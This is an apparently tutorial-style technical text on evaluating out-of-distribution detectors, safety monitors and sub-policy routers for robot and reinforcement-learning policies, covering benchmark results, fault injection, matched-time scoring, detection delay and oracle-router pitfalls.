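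Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the physics of a simulated cart and pole from a tenth to ten times the normal values and corrupted images from the video game Pong at five strengths. They tested detectors only on the versions where the policy failed. This excludes harmless changes, such as a black ceiling, so the benchmark can't measure how often a detector would stop a robot whose policy still worked.

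The engineer should choose the fault strengths before seeing any detector's scores, since choosing afterwards can accidentally favour one detector. The follow-up study did this by measuring how much each strength altered a trial run. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed this check, some because a stronger fault had less effect than a weaker one.

### Why stored recordings misrepresent changed dynamics

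Testers often edit recordings of normal drives and score the result. This works reasonably well for a camera fault, because blurring a stored frame gives roughly the frame a blurred camera would have taken, but it works badly for changes in how the robot moves.

If the robot's left wheel slips on wet grass in a live run, the robot veers left, the camera turns towards a flower bed, the policy steers back and the wheel slips again. A tester can imitate this by editing a recording from dry grass to shorten the distance travelled, but the later frames and commands still match the original route. The edited recording leaves out the view of the flower bed, which might have triggered the alarm, and any collision that would have followed. It may also contain mismatches between movement and image that no real slip would produce, which could make the fault too easy for a transition model to detect.

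Mittag and colleagues therefore inject faults in two ways. They edit stored recordings to simulate five sensor faults: noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all readings, and delayed readings. They apply the other four faults while the policy is flying the lander: a stuck engine command, movements that are too large, movements that are too large only when the main engine fires, and movements that gradually become too large. Because the policy never receives the edited readings, the test can't show whether the sensor faults would have caused a crash.

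Stored data can also mislead an engineer choosing between policies. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) compares robot policies trained with and without a VAE encoder. On a cube-transfer task, the success rate with the encoder was 4.4 points higher when the comparison used the final network from each training run, but 4.1 points lower when it used the network with the lowest loss on held-out data.

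### Measuring the task outcome

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes simulation tests that play the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Comparing each pair of runs shows which accidents the alarm prevented and which stops were unnecessary. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for such tests. In a simple version for the delivery robot, let $S$ be 1 for a drive without a collision and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all drives, the measures are

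$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{on}} - S_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{on}}, \qquad \text{availability cost} = M_{\text{off}} - M_{\text{on}}.$$

"On" and "off" refer to the alarm, and "perfect" to a robot that makes no perception errors. Suppose that such a robot never collides, and that 1,000 simulated drives give these results:

| | Alarm off | Alarm on |
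| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 60 | 20 |
| Completed deliveries | 900 | 850 |

The safety gain is 0.04, the residual hazard is 0.02, and the availability cost is 0.05. The engineer has to decide whether preventing 40 collisions is worth losing 50 deliveries. The safety gain can be negative, for example if the alarm tends to stop the robot in front of reversing cars.

Monitors can greatly reduce a system's availability in practice. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a network that helps aircraft land by camera made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

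Measuring how often rare accidents happen takes many runs. After 100 drives without a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 3%. Running the same scenarios with the alarm on and off makes the alarm's effect easier to measure, because differences between scenarios then affect both sets of runs equally.

### The plain autoencoder in OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes of the simulated lunar lander, then tested each detector on 20 episodes for each of the nine faults. An episode lasted 500 steps, and the fault began about a third of the way through. The table gives averages over the nine faults. The third column is the share of clean inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones.

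| Detector | AUROC | Clean inputs flagged | Steps until alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEDM (ensemble of dynamics models) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features (statistics of recent states) | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density (how common similar states were) | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
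| Lyapunov divergence (how fast similar trajectories separate) | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM (running total of deviations) | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The autoencoder came fifth and was not the best on any fault. At the setting that caught 95% of anomalies, the share of clean inputs it flagged ranged from 3% for its easiest fault to 95% for its hardest, where it did no better than guessing.

Some faults were hard for every detector. The best AUROC was 0.697 for delayed readings and 0.636 for movements that were too large only when the main engine fired. The best detectors detected noise, dropped readings, shuffled readings and sudden shifts almost perfectly.

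The averages also depend on the strength of the faults. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when the fault made movements 15% larger and 0.927 when it made them 120% larger.

A detector can have a high AUROC without identifying the fault. Kernel density had the highest AUROC on the stuck engine, 0.919, although it receives no information about the engine. It detected the unusual states that the lander reached because the engine was stuck. Such an alarm may come too late if the unusual state is already dangerous.

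### Matched-time scoring

Detector scores often change during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's corridor ends at a sunny window, so the VAE's error rises on every drive. The error is 0.010 and then 0.012 in the first half, and 0.018 and then 0.020 in the second. Halfway through a drive, a tester introduces a fault that has no effect. If the test compares errors after the fault with errors before it, every later error is higher and the AUROC is 1, even though the window caused the entire increase.

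Matched-time scoring compares each error after the fault with errors from the same moments of a clean run that starts identically. In this example, the clean run also has errors of 0.018 and 0.020, so the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be for a fault with no effect.

This correction made a large difference in OOD-RL-Bench. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty, Lyapunov divergence still scored an AUROC of 0.812. The autoencoder scored 0.457, so it was not unfairly favoured in this way. On the real faults, matched-time scoring reduced the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539 and that of PEDM from 0.935 to 0.874.

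Once a live fault has changed the lander's path, the clean run is no longer an exact copy. Matched-time scoring therefore still credits detecting the fault's consequences, as intended. This method works only in tests, because a robot at work has no clean copy of its current drive.

In the follow-up study, eight of the fifteen detectors could distinguish early steps from late ones on clean episodes. The study also reports a pilot test with one policy and no matched-time scoring, in which giving a detector the robot's actions appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With matched-time scoring and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.01.

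### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the first alarm. PEDM had the best AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench, but its delay averaged 272 steps, compared with 130 for the autoencoder. This was mainly because PEDM raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest one from held-out clean data, whereas most of the other detectors set their thresholds at a high percentile. PEDM's scores were usually higher on faulty steps than on matching clean steps, but often not high enough to trigger an alarm.

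The follow-up study set the threshold of nearly every detector at the 95th percentile of clean scores. PEDM's average delay in that study was 12.5 steps, and the autoencoder's was 30.7. The faults and environments also differed between the two studies, so the threshold may not explain the whole change.

Average delays are easy to misread for two other reasons. First, OOD-RL-Bench counts an episode without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps, the time left after the fault begins. A detector that responds after 10 steps in half the episodes and never in the rest therefore averages 172 steps, although no episode had that delay. Second, a detector can get a short delay by raising false alarms. One that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 19 steps on average. The engineer should therefore report the share of faults detected, the typical delay for those faults and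 the false-alarm rate together.

Smoothing lengthens the delay but can be worth it. In the follow-up study, averaging the new detector's score over 20 steps rather than using single steps raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium strength, but increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. At ten steps a second, the delivery robot would detect the fault 0.4 seconds later.

### From one environment to six

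The OOD-RL-Bench results come from one environment and one trained policy. The lander's state is eight numbers, including its position, speed and tilt, so the test avoids the problems with backgrounds and fine detail that affect camera images. None of the eight detectors was a VAE. The detectors scored each episode after it had ended, so an alarm could not prevent a crash.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* extends the tests to six simulated environments, including walking robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Its fifteen detectors still don't include a VAE. The plain autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.861, ranking eleventh, while the best detector averaged 0.958.

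That average is higher than in OOD-RL-Bench, but the main comparison used only the four faults that passed the strength check in every environment, and three of those alter the observations directly. Results on some of the other faults show a weakness that the average hides:

| Fault | Autoencoder AUROC | PEDM AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-link arm, movements too large | 0.539 | 0.948 |
| Two-link arm, movements gradually growing | 0.524 | 0.894 |
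| Lunar lander, movements too large | 0.589 | 0.790 |
| Lunar lander, delayed readings | 0.507 | 0.733 |
| Breakout, movements too large | 0.812 | 0.727 |

The autoencoder performed close to chance on several faults that affect movement or timing, as expected of a detector that scores one state at a time. It did better than PEDM in Breakout, probably because the simulated fault there acts on the observations.

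A VAE trained on single states would probably have the same weakness, but one that models transitions might not. Neither study includes COTD, whose conditional VAEs had higher overall AUROCs than PEDM in Prashant and colleagues' tests.

### DEXTER and noise that persists

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks relied too much on noise that is independent at each step, or on constant changes such as stronger gravity. A smudge on a lens produces similar errors in frame after frame. To imitate such errors, they added noise throughout each episode and, at a random moment, made it correlated over time without changing its strength.

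PEDM did little better than guessing in most of these tests. A VAE that scores single frames would probably miss the change in the noise too, because each frame contains about as much noise as before. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, had the best AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests. It calculates many statistics over the last ten states, including the number of peaks and how closely each value resembles earlier ones, and scores them with isolation forests, which measure how easily random splits separate a new value from familiar ones.

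Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps from before and after the change in the same episode without matching them by time, so a detector whose scores drift during an episode could appear to detect the change. In the follow-up study, PEDM was among the detectors that could tell early steps from late ones, but DEXTER was not. Drifting scores are therefore unlikely to explain DEXTER's lead.

The ranking reversed for severe, sudden changes. When a strong force pushed the cart and pole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.0 and DEXTER 0.56. In the follow-up study, the two were nearly equal, at 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. DEXTER also took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, depending on the environment, and 117 milliseconds is too slow for a robot that captures ten frames a second. The choice of faults in a benchmark can evidently determine which detector scores higher, so engineers should test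 detectors on the faults their robot is likely to encounter.

### Testing a router

A router needs the same kind of live test, plus a confusion matrix, which counts how often it runs each sub-policy in each setting. These invented figures come from 100 drives in each setting, with one choice per drive:

| Actual setting | Corridor sub-policy | Car-park sub-policy | Lawn sub-policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
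| Corridor | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Car park | 6 | 85 | 9 |
| Lawn | 2 | 18 | 80 |

The router is right on 255 of 300 drives, or 85%. If the right sub-policy succeeds 90% of the time and a wrong one 20%, the overall success rate is

$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.795,$$

or 79.5%. An oracle router, for which the tester supplies the correct setting, would reach 90%. Perfect routing would therefore add 10.5 points. Making the right sub-policies succeed every time, without improving the router, would add 8.5.

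The engineer should also compare the router with a single policy used in all three settings. If that policy succeeds on 80% of drives, the router has to choose correctly on at least 86% of drives to match it.

Most of the errors in the matrix confuse the car park with a neighbouring setting. If the wrong sub-policy succeeds 70% of the time across all the errors, overall success is 87% with the same routing accuracy.

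Mistakes also add up over a journey. If a delivery has five stretches, each with a new choice of policy and an independent 79.5% chance of success, the robot completes 32% of deliveries, compared with 59% under the oracle router. Accuracy on separate frames may not reveal this gap, so the test should include complete journeys.

Some tests use a different oracle that tries every sub-policy and keeps the best result for each scenario. This can greatly overstate what a router could achieve. Suppose three identical sub-policies each have an independent 50% chance of success in every scenario. If each gets one attempt, at least one will succeed in 87.5% of scenarios on average, but a router that chooses one of them will still succeed in only 50%.

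Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found this effect in five vision-language models that differed only in their random training seed. They counted a geometry problem as covered if a model solved it in at least 10% of attempts. The oracle appeared to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single model. When they randomly shuffled each problem's answers among the models, the average gap was still 9.6 points. None of the routers they tested produced a detectable gain.

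They corrected for this by using half the attempts to choose the best model for each problem and the other half to measure its success, which reduced the gap to 2 points. The delivery robot's engineer could split repeated drives the same way before building a router.

Selection can be worth pursuing when an oracle's choice does much better than the policy's own. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) tests a selector that chooses among a robot policy's candidate action plans, not among sub-policies. With the robot running, the selector raised task success from 76.9% to 81.6%. The gain was 10.7 points when the robot started in an altered position, where an oracle tested on separate attempts beat the policy's own plan by 22.2 points. When the object layout had changed, the oracle's advantage was 3.1 points.

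To test how the router handles unknown settings, the engineer can remove the lawn autoencoder and sub-policy and drive on the lawn. The router should call the fallback. Repeating this for the corridor and the car park gives three tests without any new data. The engineer also needs to report how often the same thresholds reject familiar settings, because a router that always calls the fallback would pass all three tests.

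The engineer should compare the number of switches with the number of real boundaries. If a route crosses four boundaries and the router switches 31 times, at least 27 switches are unnecessary. The engineer should also log how long the router takes to switch after each crossing, because a long waiting period can reduce the number of switches by leaving the wrong sub-policy in control.

### From symptom to cause

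| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many alarms on ordinary drives | Threshold set on the VAE's training frames, or a score that mostly measures detail | Reset the threshold on held-out drives, and plot the error against PNG file size |
| High AUROC, but late alarms or none | Threshold too high, or too much smoothing | Plot the scores around the start of each fault with the threshold marked |
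| AUROC much lower with matched times | Scores that drift during every drive | Label the later part of clean drives as faulty and measure the AUROC |
| Detects new lamps but not slipping wheels | A score based on single frames | Test a model of transitions on the same drives |
| Works on recordings but not on the robot | Edited faults that differ from real ones, or slow computation | Apply the fault live and log the time of each score |
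| Alarms in time, but as many collisions | A fallback that doesn't avoid the danger | Trigger the fallback by hand at the same moments |
| One sub-policy runs almost everywhere | An autoencoder with low errors on everything | Compare z-scores instead of raw errors |
| Accurate routing but poor task success | Weak sub-policies, or mistakes at critical places | Repeat the drives with an oracle router |
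| Unknown settings never trigger the fallback | A router that only ranks the losses | Compare each loss with its own threshold |
| Rapid switching near a boundary | Nearly equal losses | Plot the losses, then add a margin or a waiting period |
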